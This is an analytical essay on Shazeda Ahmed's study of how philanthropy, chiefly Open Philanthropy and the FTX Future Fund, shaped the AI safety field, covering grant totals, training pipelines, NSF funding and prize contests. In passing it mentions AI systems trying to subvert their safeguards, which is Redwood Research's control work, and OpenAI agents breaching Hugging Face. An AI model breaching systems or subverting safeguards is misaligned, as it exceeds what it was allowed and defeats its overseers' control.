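# Shazeda Ahmed on philanthropic funding of AI safety and existential risk research

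## What did Ahmed and her co-authors study, and why did they start from the money?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It began as a hobby for a few small groups, many of them online, and by the early 2020s it had salaried researchers, training programmes and the attention of governments. Philanthropists paid for a good part of that growth. Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studies the people in this field and how they produce and spread their ideas. She wrote *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. The online journal First Monday published it in April 2024.

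Ahmed received her doctorate from Berkeley in 2022 with a dissertation on China's social credit system, according to her biography on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. For the dissertation, she interviewed people in China about how the state passes blacklists of offenders to technology companies. She told UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that Americans had wrongly believed that every Chinese citizen had a morality score. She started the AI safety work as a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where her four co-authors were colleagues, and continued it at UCLA.

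### The ideas and the two funders

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and directs money and careers to them. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says that philosophy graduate students at Oxford and Cambridge founded it. One of their ideas was "earning to give", which meant taking the best-paid job available and donating a tenth of the income, then gradually more. To choose among causes, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asks how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. AI risk did well on all three when few people worked on it. Ahmed argues that it has since attracted so much money that nobody can still call it neglected.

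Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, and longtermists give such risks more weight because they count the loss of everyone who would otherwise have lived. If a trillion people could live in the centuries ahead, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation. A donor who accepts those numbers will find few charities that do as much good.

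How far ahead longtermists look is different from how soon they expect trouble, though the two are easily confused. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, an essay for the blog Crooked Timber, Ahmed (2023) described the idea of safety behind that year's British AI Safety Summit as focused on "a future hundreds of years from now". That fits longtermists' reasons for caring about AI much better than it fits when the danger is expected. On Overthink, Ahmed herself mentioned people in the field who expect either disaster or utopia within three to five years. Someone with that forecast can worry about AI for the sake of people already alive, without being a longtermist.

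The two most important grantmakers here are Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and was for many years the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group critical of the industry's talk of superintelligence, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people want) at $336 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, financed the much newer FTX Future Fund, which made longtermist grants during 2022 until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. The Future Fund is the only funder that Ahmed and her co-authors name in their introduction.

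### Why the project began in 2022

Ahmed had been meeting these people at academic and industry events since she was a graduate student at Berkeley. In 2019, while she was doing fieldwork in China, acquaintances from the Bay Area told her about effective altruism. Some wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community. She thought of them as a close-knit group on the margins of discussions about AI.

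In an interview with Hendrix (2024) on the Tech Policy Press podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said the community was already close-knit and "very well distributed in places to have influence" when Bankman-Fried's money arrived, and she expected the new capital to boost it. She wanted to see how it would do so and, above all, how outsiders would come in. She said some came for funding, such as computer science professors who took a grant to buy themselves out of teaching without asking what project was behind it.

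The guess was that the Future Fund accelerated the community's growth. Ahmed and her four co-authors date the community to the early 2000s, so a fund that lasted less than a year cannot account for its existence, and Ahmed has not suggested that it does. But the fund changed the supply of money unusually sharply, at a time when a researcher could watch what followed.

She gave UCLA DataX a different account of how she came to the subject. She had been following the story of an AI arms race between the United States and China, and noticed it turning into a story about a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would outperform people at most tasks. She wanted to know why the belief that AGI will solve all social problems was, as she put it, drawing "far more funding" than work on the everyday harms of AI. The two accounts are compatible, since in both an idea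 she had known as marginal suddenly had a lot of money behind it. But she gave no figures for the funding comparison, and it needs some before anyone can rely on it.

### From a list of grants to a map of the field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and her co-authors ask how the AI safety community is "developed and maintained through social, intellectual, and organizational practices". Their question does not mention money, but they found the community through its funding.

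Ahmed described the group's method in her 2023 essay. Beginning in spring 2022, the Princeton group read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to longtermism and effective altruism. To work out what the field meant by "AI safety", they identified the research, community-building, fellowships and new institutions that donors were paying for. Then they described the overall results of this spending. On Overthink, Ahmed said that to learn who does AI safety work, "we started by looking at" the Future Fund.

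I would not call that a strange place to start.

A young field has no professional register, and its members disagree about its boundaries, but a grant is a dated record that somebody thought a project belonged. Starting from grants introduces selection bias, because a sample that begins with a longtermist fund's grantees will include many longtermists and tend to miss safety researchers paid by a company or from an ordinary university budget. Such a sample can show what donors chose to build, but it is much weaker evidence of how large a share of the whole field they built.

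Ahmed and her co-authors describe their findings with two terms from the study of science. They define an epistemic community as a group with "clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production". Its epistemic culture, a concept they take from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, is the set of practices its members use to decide what counts as knowledge and to pass it on. Two groups could hold the same values and still have quite different cultures if, for example, one waited for journal review while the other built on recent forum posts.

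Researchers can count evidence of practices like these. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The estimate is rough because a single coder assessed only ten papers, and without a matching sample from the rest of AI research, the result can't show that alignment is unusual. Still, researchers could use this kind of measurement to quantify an epistemic culture.

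Who belongs to the AI safety community depends on how the field is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the meaning of the term, quotes Ahmed and her co-authors as writing that practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" caused by deploying machine learning, and classifies this as the Catastrophic Conception. If AI safety means work on catastrophe, the donors who care most about catastrophe will be prominent in the field almost by definition. A broader definition that included the safety of medical software or driverless cars would bring in other funders.

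At an early talk, Sam Bowman, a New York University computer scientist then on leave at the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that most advocates for AI safety came from the communities around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism. He added that a growing number of newcomers had no tie to those ideas. Ahmed answers that the newcomers must still pass through institutions that the epistemic culture has shaped. This answer matters because it lets her and her co-authors count someone who rejects effective altruism as a participant in a culture that effective altruists built. However, people can pass through an institution without adopting its beliefs.

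The study does not closely compare the AI safety community with AI ethics, a loose label for research and advocacy on present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Ahmed and her co-authors say in their introduction that they will not explore parallel communities in depth, because they want to give a rich description of this one. That limit is reasonable for a descriptive paper, but readers cannot learn from it whether AI ethics researchers depend on their own funders in a similar way. Ahmed told Overthink that the supposed opposition between the two camps has never made sense to her, and that she does not describe her own work as AI ethics.

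Ahmed and the same colleagues also had a second project at Princeton, which a Princeton CITP seminar notice lists separately as a study of the working practices of people in alignment. Ahmed has described asking such people what they do every day and how they know they are making progress. Her comments in interviews that most of those she has spoken to are "very earnest", and that not all of them identify as effective altruists, may well draw more on that project than on the First Monday paper.

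### Four sites

The introduction opens with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that surpass human intelligence, and she finds web forums where people argue about the future of AI. She takes a job building large language models and reads forum papers on safety in her spare time. She later realises that the community behind her career also shapes what companies, journalists and policymakers think.

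Her path runs through the first of the paper's four sites, online community-building, which covers career advice and forums such as LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum. 80,000 Hours keeps a job board sorted by cause, where a reader persuaded by the forums to change career can find a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, or more recently at Microsoft or in the British government.

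The second site is forecasting. In one version, organisations hire professional forecasters to predict, for example, when a model will reach a given score on a benchmark, and to defend the prediction. If a model reaches the score early, Ahmed writes, some in the field take it as a sign that AI is developing faster than anyone can make it safe, and so as a reason to invest more in safety research. She clearly regards this as self-serving. But a model that beats a careful forecast is evidence that progress has outrun expectations, and updating on it is sensible. Her essay does not discuss how the same people respond when a model arrives late, which would help show whether their reasoning is self-serving.

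The third site is research papers. Ahmed sorts their subjects into four categories: monitoring the unexpected abilities that appear as models grow, aligning systems with human values, making systems robust against rare disasters such as a crash in automated trading, and "systemic safety", which includes privacy, cybersecurity and algorithmic bias. Elsewhere in the essay she sharply separates speculative risks from documented harms. The last category fits poorly with that distinction because bias is a central subject of AI ethics, and the two fields were evidently less separate in the research than in the public argument.

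The fourth site is prize competitions, in which entrants submit code or papers in response to a technical challenge and compete for prize money of up to $1 million. Organisers increasingly attach these contests to academic computer science conferences.

### What the authors say the grants did

Ahmed and her co-authors write in the introduction to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that ideas about AI and existential risk entered the mainstream in 2022, and that Bankman-Fried's capital propelled the shift "in part". They say that many of the organisations, media projects and individuals the Future Fund chose to fund strengthened the effective altruist and longtermist communities and extended their influence over how outsiders think about AI. Within a year, talk of extinction was regularly in the news and policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were turning to the community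 for solutions.

The qualifier "in part" is needed because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month that FTX collapsed, and most of the public alarm came afterwards. Ahmed told the podcast Overthink that the release was "the main thing that happened" to make sceptical people on the fringes of these communities suddenly worry. She also said that the field would not have caught public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. Both could be true if the money had put organisations and spokespeople in place before journalists went looking for them. But the effects of the two causes are hard to separate because they arrived together, and a description of where grants went is not enough by itself to show how much either contributed.

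The collapse of the Future Fund could have left Ahmed and her co-authors with no community to study. Ahmed recalled to Hendrix that, during the work, she had asked her co-authors why it would have been worth doing if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. They answered that they would at least understand how AI hype cycles work, and how such cycles lead people to accept beliefs without much criticism and build careers on them. The community grew instead, which suggests that other donors, the arrival of ChatGPT, or conviction did more to sustain it than the Future Fund's money. Ahmed was still presenting the research in May 2025, at a talk that the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, co-hosted.

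### How the paper came out

The paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Both work with Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. Burrell told Hendrix that she knew of many papers about power in AI that had not found a publisher, including one of her own, and asked around for more. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had objected that such papers seemed negative about the computing community or generalised too much about people. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" appears to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

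The editors then had the contributors review one another's work in what Metcalf called a "supportive" process. If their diagnosis is right, this got around a real obstacle. It also meant that the reviewers already shared the papers' view that power was the thing to name. A referee from within AI safety would probably have pressed harder on the selection of cases and on the inference from funding to belief. Ahmed makes a related complaint that AI safety researchers post work on forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's work.

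## How much money was there, who gave it, and what grew?

Ahmed is right that philanthropists have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety. Coefficient Giving, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), estimated that donors gave about twenty times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. Climate work received $9 billion to $15 billion, which implies that AI safety and security received roughly $450 million to $750 million in 2024.

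Whether AI safety is still neglected depends on the comparison. Ahmed points out that it has far more money than it used to. Coefficient Giving compares its funding with climate funding and with the size of the danger, and calls it underfunded. Coefficient Giving's staff were appealing to people who could give at least $250,000 a year, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Grant totals can't settle the disagreement between someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at several percent and finds these sums small, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary and finds them absurd.

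Ahmed also told Overthink that the people who want to stop AI development until proper safeguards exist are "not particularly well funded". That is probably true of grassroots campaigners, but less so of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The institute started with $10 million from Elon Musk and has made about $39 million in grants. Some of that money paid for research, so the amount supporting the pause campaign is smaller and hard to determine.

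### Open Philanthropy and the OpenAI grant

Holden Karnofsky built up Open Philanthropy's AI risk programme from 2016. By 2023 it had made $330 million in grants, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. AlgorithmWatch gives nearly the same figure but describes it as funding for alignment research, which is too narrow. Campos and Schiff list grants for conferences, fellowships, courses for young researchers and the running costs of whole organisations, including the field's two oldest institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Open Philanthropy also funded policy work. In 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

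BlueDot Impact, one of its training grantees, has taught more than 4,500 people in online courses. MATS, another training grantee, pairs early-career researchers with mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Most MATS applicants already want such a career, so the 80% doesn't measure what the training added.

Open Philanthropy's yearly grants for technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017 and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. Most of the 2017 increase came from one $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than two years old.

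People in AI safety still argue about that grant. Critics say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI progress, which they think raises the risk. Defenders, including Dustin Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere or raised its next round a little sooner, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety at the lab.

The reply that OpenAI could have replaced the money is fairly persuasive. The grant was equal to 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founding donors had pledged, though pledges aren't always paid in full. The claim that the grant gave Open Philanthropy a say is weaker, because Campos and Schiff give no example of a decision that went differently as a result of its involvement. If there was no such decision, the defence implies that the grant did no harm but also achieved almost nothing.

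### The Future Fund's own accounts

The Future Fund meant to spend much faster. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, its staff said they planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle manage $1 billion. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in the first four months.

AI accounted for 76 of these and about $20 million, or 15% of the money. The largest category was effective altruism itself, at $34 million, followed by work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe, at $30 million. These figures support the claim in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the Fund strengthened the effective altruist and longtermist communities, but they don't suggest that it spent mainly on AI.

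Most of the AI grants were small, and outsiders picked them. The Fund had given more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend at their discretion, subject to a staff check, typically within 72 hours. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, worth about $11 million. Another 15 came from an open call that drew over 1,700 applications. The Fund's staff, who controlled the largest sums, chose one AI project, which received $5 million.

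By 1 September, the Future Fund had committed over $210 million, including over $50 million promised by regrantors (ChainCatcher, *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million*, 2022). If AI's share had stayed at 15%, roughly $32 million of the total would have been for AI. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards, received $6.6 million in July.

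These were commitments, and the FTX bankruptcy in November stopped payment of whatever the Fund still owed. Some grantees had to return money they had already received. Redwood could withstand the loss because Open Philanthropy had given it $10.7 million that year and gave another $5.3 million in 2023. About two-thirds of all regrants were under $50,000, and someone living on one of those probably had no other funder.

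### Which research grew

By October 2024, Open Philanthropy's public database listed $28 million in technical safety grants for that year. About 68% of this went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what a model is able or inclined to do. Open Philanthropy puts its full-year total at about $50 million. Both figures are well below the 2021 peak.

The widest attempt to compare funding with research dates from July 2026. Its compiler logged 323 events in the field's history from 2005 to June 2026, sorted 79 grants and programme budgets worth $764 million by research direction, and counted the preprints that matched keywords for each direction. A combined search across the whole field, which counted each paper once, found 351 safety papers for 2021 and 3,813 for 2025.

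Funding and paper counts often grew in different fields. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, went from 69 papers to 657 over the same four years. The compiler could trace only about $1 million in grants to it, and calculated that it received 37 times the attention expected from its grants. Evaluations received $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025 and most of it from governments. Papers on training models with human feedback rose from 25 to 1,777, largely because companies had made the method a standard part of building chatbots.

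The compiler acknowledges that keywords catch irrelevant papers, some categories overlap, and recent years are better documented than early ones. But the grant data have larger gaps than those caveats suggest. The list has 79 entries for two decades, while the Future Fund alone made 76 AI grants in four months. It credits Open Philanthropy with $1.5 million for evaluations, but the October 2024 count implies about $19 million in that year alone. The compiler also contrasts a $160 million "launch pledge" by the Future Fund with $18.7 million paid out for AI safety. The $160 million is actually what Fund staff had committed to all causes by September, so the comparison means very little.

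A claim that governance funding grew 46-fold between 2018 and 2023, from $0.4 million to $18.4 million, has a similar problem. It omits 2019, the year of the $55 million grant to CSET. If that grant is spread evenly over five years, it adds $11 million a year, and funding appears to have grown a little more than twofold from 2020 to 2023.

The broad trends are still believable, because the number of papers rose too steeply for noisy keywords to explain. The 37-fold gap for interpretability is much less reliable. A good part of it must reflect work that companies pay for themselves. Investors have also started funding interpretability, and the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million, about fifty times the grants on the list.

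### One year's money, counted four ways

How concentrated the funding looks depends on what the total includes. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that gathers other people's estimates, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. It attributes $63.6 million to Open Philanthropy, $32.4 million to governments and $8.2 million to corporate funders. The table starts from the midpoint of the philanthropic range. Its last row adds a guess at what companies spend on their own safety staff, based on 200 researchers at $400,000 a year, the salary Ahmed mentioned on Overthink for alignment work at Anthropic.

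| What the total includes | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | $120 million | 53% |
| Plus government | $152 million | 42% |
| Plus corporate funders | $161 million | 40% |
| Plus 200 company researchers | $241 million | 26% |

The same $63.6 million is half the field's money or a quarter of it, depending on what counts as the field's money. The top row is the relevant one for a nonprofit that can't take company money without losing its independence. The bottom row is closer to the situation of a researcher choosing between a grant and a job at Anthropic.

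The wiki's total is also far below the $450 million to $750 million implied by Coefficient Giving's climate comparison. Dividing $63.6 million by that range would give a share of 8% to 14%, which people in the field would not find credible. The two totals evidently count different things, and a share is meaningful only if both numbers come from the same count.

In October 2025, shortly before it took the name Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and that others could correct their blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to see that more capable AI was making technical safety work more valuable, and was now catching up.

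It added that many of its main grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. For each dollar they raise elsewhere, Good Ventures can then give roughly one more. It also advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, so it influences more funding than its own share.

### More money since 2025

Coefficient Giving has grown quickly. Its capacity-building team, one of three that work on AI risk, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for AI. That is nearly half of what the entire AI programme had granted by 2023. The organisation also announced $40 million for technical safety research in 2025 and is now looking for founders to start new AI safety initiatives through its *Project Tailwind*. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI had called Redwood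 in to investigate after its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

Governments are the other large source. The July 2026 list has about $339 million from public bodies, 44% of the total, led by $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million from the British research agency ARIA. The compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful. Several of the public figures are budgets that governments have announced for years ahead, including Canada's $36.5 million over five years, and the compiler had no total for Coefficient's AI giving in 2025.

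Ahmed told Overthink that the community had also "spun up" a pool of about $20 million in public money at the National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy put $5 million into that programme, which is a good example of a private donor drawing in a public one. But Ahmed gives the community rather too much credit for a federal agency's decision.

The largest new donors may be people who build AI. Anthropic sold shares to the public this autumn. KQED reported in *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI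 listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public. Most of that would go to causes other than AI safety, but 1% would be $400 million a year, close to the low estimate of philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2024.

More donors would make funding less concentrated by the usual measure, but wouldn't make the field much more independent. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and another major safety donor, already have much of their wealth tied to AI. If he is right, a crash would leave old and new funders with less to give at the same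 time. One of the people Chen consulted thought this might not be a problem, since safety funding would matter less if AI had stalled. That is reasonable about the danger, but organisations would still need money to pay their staff.

### Artificial general intelligence and everyday harms

Coefficient, the biggest AI safety funder, still gives more to global health than to AI safety, though one of the Overthink hosts worried that AI draws money away from causes such as deworming in Kenya. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put Coefficient's commitments to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell at $4.5 billion over three years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, at least double what all philanthropists together gave to AI safety in 2024.

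In her 2026 interview with UCLA DataX, Ahmed compared money for the utopian view of AGI with money for work on AI's everyday harms. She didn't say whether she meant philanthropy or all investment. If she meant all investment, she is obviously right that the utopian view gets more, because companies raise money to build AI they expect to sell, and few investors expect a return from research on discrimination.

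The gap in philanthropic funding is smaller, though probably real. In October 2025 ten American foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a $500 million commitment over five years to give people more say in how AI affects work, education, culture and democracy. That averages $100 million a year, between a seventh and a quarter of the 2024 estimate for AI safety. Foundations also fund such work outside the coalition, so the true gap must be narrower.

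It would still be a mistake to count AI safety grants as money for the belief Ahmed described, because many recipients think AGI could kill everyone, and some want nobody to build it. This argument is weaker for the $30 million that went to OpenAI, because the laboratory's stated goal was to build AGI.

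## By what routes does Ahmed say money shapes the field?

Most of the funding Ahmed describes influences the field either before the research, when a student picks a career or a professor picks a project, or afterward, when a reporter or a Senate aide needs somebody to explain AI. She doesn't accuse donors of paying researchers to reach a particular conclusion.

### Students

On Overthink, Ahmed described college students who set up AI safety groups, which connect them to a network of philanthropies, fellowships and boot camps. She said some end up at companies such as Anthropic, telling themselves they are working on the problem. She also said The Washington Post's reporting on these campus groups drew partly on her team's research. *FTX grants*, a list of the Future Fund's payments, includes $490,000 in July 2022 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, a summer programme for students.

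A donor who funds training can change what people study without arguing with anyone. A student who spends the summer on AI safety learns its open problems, meets the people working on them and hears about jobs, instead of studying hiring algorithms that discriminate. This is also cheap, because the donor pays for only a few months of training, and if the student joins a company, the company pays for the rest of their career.

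Ahmed also lists a small canon that newcomers share: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill were all philosophers at Oxford, and their books treat humanity's survival as the main thing at stake. Someone who comes to AI through these books will probably think of extinction before wrongful arrests by facial recognition.

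Ahmed also recommends the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes "public" effective altruism, with its palatable causes such as animal welfare, from a "core" of more contestable ideas about AI and transhumanism. In Ahmed's summary, the public causes covertly introduce people to the core ideas. Gleiberman also compares the movement's structure to that of the Federalist Society, the network of American conservative lawyers. That comparison, to a deliberate career pipeline, is a good one. The claim of concealment is harder to accept, since the movement promotes books that contain the supposedly hidden ideas. Ahmed herself wonders how much people who join notice any such distinction, and says many mainly want a community that will take their worries seriously.

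Funders don't deny that they recruit people into the field, and Coefficient Giving has a capacity-building team for that purpose. Medical charities have likewise long paid for doctoral students to study the diseases they care about. The dispute is over whether the training changes minds or mostly helps people who were already worried. Ahmed's interviews with people in the field can't settle that, because they leave out students who took a course, found it unconvincing and moved on to other work.

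### Professors and the National Science Foundation

Ahmed told Hendrix that the computer scientists who used Future Fund grants to buy out a semester's teaching thought of the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". She didn't name them or say how many there were, so it is impossible to say how common this was.

In Ahmed's example, the donor's money influences what people study, and it does so just as effectively when they have no interest in longtermism. A semester went to a project the donor had chosen to support, and the resulting paper adds a respectable university's name to the field. But a professor who never learned what the donor believed can't have slanted the results to please the donor.

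Her other university example is the $20 million programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic computer science. On Overthink she said the community had pushed this money through institutions poorly equipped to handle work that many researchers consider pseudoscientific. The programme's documents support only part of her claim.

Open Philanthropy's $5 million was a quarter of the planned total. According to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the call for proposals followed a year of negotiation, and Open Philanthropy's support was "essential to creating this opportunity".

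The donor then had much less control. Under the terms of NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency ran the peer review and decided the awards, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The two funders could still see the proposals, the anonymized reviewer comments, and later the projects' progress reports, all of which are useful to a grantmaker looking for academics to fund.

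Open Philanthropy had more room to influence the scope of the call. NSF asked for work on "unknown unknowns", on reading the internal logic of trained models, and on systems that competently pursue the wrong objective, all familiar concerns in AI safety. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at standard tasks. AI safety researchers often worry that such projects can speed up AI development while being presented as safety work. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which many people in the field would have wanted to include.

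The first round of awards looks very little like the work Ahmed had in mind. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 university projects, most of them about robots, self-driving cars, power grids or the mathematics of learning by trial and error. Two dealt with generative AI, and one of those, led from Ahmed's university, listed preventing bias and discrimination among its aims. None of the published summaries mentions extinction. On Overthink, Ahmed had cited computer scientists who want AI safety to look more like systems engineering, which is used to keep aircraft safe, and much of the money went to research of that kind. Even if the programme was meant to address fears about superintelligence, NSF's reviewers chose projects on other problems.

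### Think tanks, nonprofits and pollsters

Ahmed says the AI safety community has built its own philanthropies, nonprofits, think tanks and polling organisations. The pollsters measure what share of the public thinks AI will kill everyone, and the results then go to journalists and legislators. When people ask her whether this distorts such institutions, she says that it doesn't and that the community is using them "the way they have been designed to be used".

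In her explanation, Ahmed borrows the phrase "computing as synecdoche" from a paper on the social roles of computing. It means that a computer system can expose existing problems in the institution around it. Her example is Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which welfare algorithms reveal how the state was already treating poor people. Ahmed applies the same reasoning to AI safety. If a small group with money could get its view into the press and policy so quickly, she argues, both were already open to anyone with money, and she criticizes how "fragile" this shows they were.

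This is one of her better arguments, but it makes her criticism less specific to AI safety, because an oil company or a civil rights foundation could use the same methods. It also means that showing who paid for a survey isn't enough to discredit it. In February 2023 Monmouth University's polling institute, which is not an AI safety organisation, found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence. "Could one day" is loose wording, and people will agree that many things could one day happen. Still, this kind of public worry shows up even without a sympathetic pollster. A donor can, however, pay for the question to be asked every few months until reporters treat the answer as a regular statistic.

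Donors can also fund work on a subject they choose at an organisation that already has a reputation. The Future Fund's payments include $1 million for a researcher and an assistant to spend three years on skilled immigration and AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, which dates from 1945. The grant ensured that a well-known think tank would address immigration in connection with AI, without anyone having to tell the researcher what to conclude.

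### Prizes

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines prize competitions as its fourth site. Navaie reads the paper as a warning about "epistemic monoculture", a field where everyone reasons the same way, and says the paper found heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Two contests show how a donor can produce some of this uniformity while sincerely asking for criticism.

On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its views about AI. Beckstead and colleagues (2022) explained in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that their grants rested on difficult judgments that few outsiders had examined. They thought it really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and wanted to find out before they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI. The largest prizes depended on how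 much an entry led Nick Beckstead, who ran the Fund, to change his estimates of three probabilities.

| Proposition | Starting estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it ends or drastically curtails humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
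| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

These terms rewarded disagreement with the Fund rather than flattery, and they paid more for more extreme disagreement. Someone who agreed with the Fund could still win $200,000 for writing the standard reference on one of the questions, and the prize for the standard critique was the same.

But it paid only for disagreement about three numbers. One reader pointed out that the Fund had said it might be right about AI but wrong about which aspects to work on, yet an entrant who proved this could win nothing. Neither could someone who showed that another cause was more important. The same reader noted that a tenfold cut in the estimated cost of solving alignment would change the Fund's priorities as much as cutting the risk from 15% to 1.5%, and would probably be easier to argue for. Beckstead replied that the team had preferred to start with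 something it could "communicate and judge relatively cleanly". That is a sensible reason, but it also meant that the donor's convenience determined what a few hundred people thought about for three months.

The Fund also said it found deductively valid arguments in the style of analytic philosophy persuasive, especially with explicit subjective probabilities. It added that technical experts would be more convincing if they were comfortable thinking in those terms. These were only suggestions, but with $1.5 million available, most entrants would take them seriously. Ahmed's own model is the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied AI laboratories in the 1980s and asked what people there thought they were doing when they did AI. It is hard to see how the findings of a study like that could be expressed as a change in any of the three probabilities.

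Entrants could publish anywhere, though the Fund would repost outside work to the forums where effective altruists and AI safety researchers talk. The judges would not read everything, and relied partly on people they trusted to point out what deserved attention. The Fund made some effort to reach outsiders by asking for publicity among philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022). One philosopher joked there that he would offer to split the money with the judges if they adjusted their beliefs.

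To check its own bias, the Fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to review some of the entries. If the panel thought the Fund had wrongly refused an entry one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. This gave real weight to outside judgment, but the panel would review entries that forum readers had upvoted or nominated, so it might never see an argument that the community ignored.

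FTX collapsed in November, before the deadline, and the Fund's team resigned. Open Philanthropy then announced its own contest, partly so that people who had started essays would not have wasted their effort. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offered $225,000 in six prizes and kept two of the Fund's three questions almost unchanged: the chance of AGI by 2043, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it arrives by 2070. An anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy employees would judge the essays, giving two-thirds of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying concepts. The panel members' estimates of catastrophe ran from about 5% to about 50%. Although that range is wide, no judge would already have agreed with a critic who put the risk at one in a thousand.

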